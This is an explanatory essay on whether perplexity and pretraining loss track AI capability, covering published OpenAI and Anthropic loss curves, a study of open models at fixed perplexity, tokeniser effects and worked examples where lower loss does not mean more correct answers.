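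OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Perplexity can change little while models improve, as it did in the slow first period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Judged by perplexity alone, the two models would be almost as hard to tell apart as two models tied at the floor of a hard test.

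Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan used capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how much this matters, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

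| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and ranks third. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on loss could also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

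In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, Ivanov estimated how much open models improve when perplexity is held constant. For 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index from each model's release date and its log-perplexity before later training. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 index points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group. The sample is small, and models whose developers were trying to stay under a perplexity limit might behave differently.

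The figures for the most recent models are still useful evidence of progress in pretraining. But perplexity would distort a scale from GPT-3 to the present, because it misses gains from the later training that made recent models strong. Hard tests also distort such a scale, since they hide differences between weak early models.

### Tokenisers, closed models and later training

Perplexity is also hard to compare between model families because it is averaged per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Two models given the same 1,000-character passage may average over different numbers of tokens.

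| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 250 | 2.0 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Q | 200 | 2.4 | 480 | 0.48 |

P looks better per token, but Q gives the whole passage a higher probability. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o.

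The choice of text also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. One critic objected that OpenAI's use of code favours recent models, which train on more of it. Ivanov found that web text, code and other material gave much the same result for open models, which weakens this objection. He used only text written after all the models' training data ended, so that none could have memorised it. In a comparison going back to GPT-2, such text would disadvantage the oldest models because it would mention people, products and events that appeared after their training.

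A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more right answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each. A cautious model gives the right option a probability of 60% on 80 questions and 40% on the other 20. A bolder model gives it 99% on 85 questions and 1% on the other 15. The bolder model is right more often, but its average loss is higher, 0.70 against 0.59, because its 15 confident mistakes add so much to the total. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that can never write the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable it was otherwise.

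Anyone can calculate these probabilities for any text using GPT-2 or another model with public weights. Outsiders often can't do so for closed models, because the companies that sell access may show only written answers, or probabilities for just a few of the most likely tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that OpenAI shut off access to two of the models they had tested, so nobody outside the company can repeat those measurements.

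Even when evaluators can see a model's probabilities, training after pretraining makes them harder to interpret. This training rewards good answers rather than accurate text prediction, so the probabilities may no longer reflect how likely the model is to be right. Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the right option straight after the question therefore measures answering without reasoning, which the model wouldn't normally do, and the probability after the reasoning is often close to 0 or 1, depending on which answer the reasoning reached. For a closed reasoning model at the floor, evaluators can instead ask each question many times and count the right answers, which requires only the model's written output.
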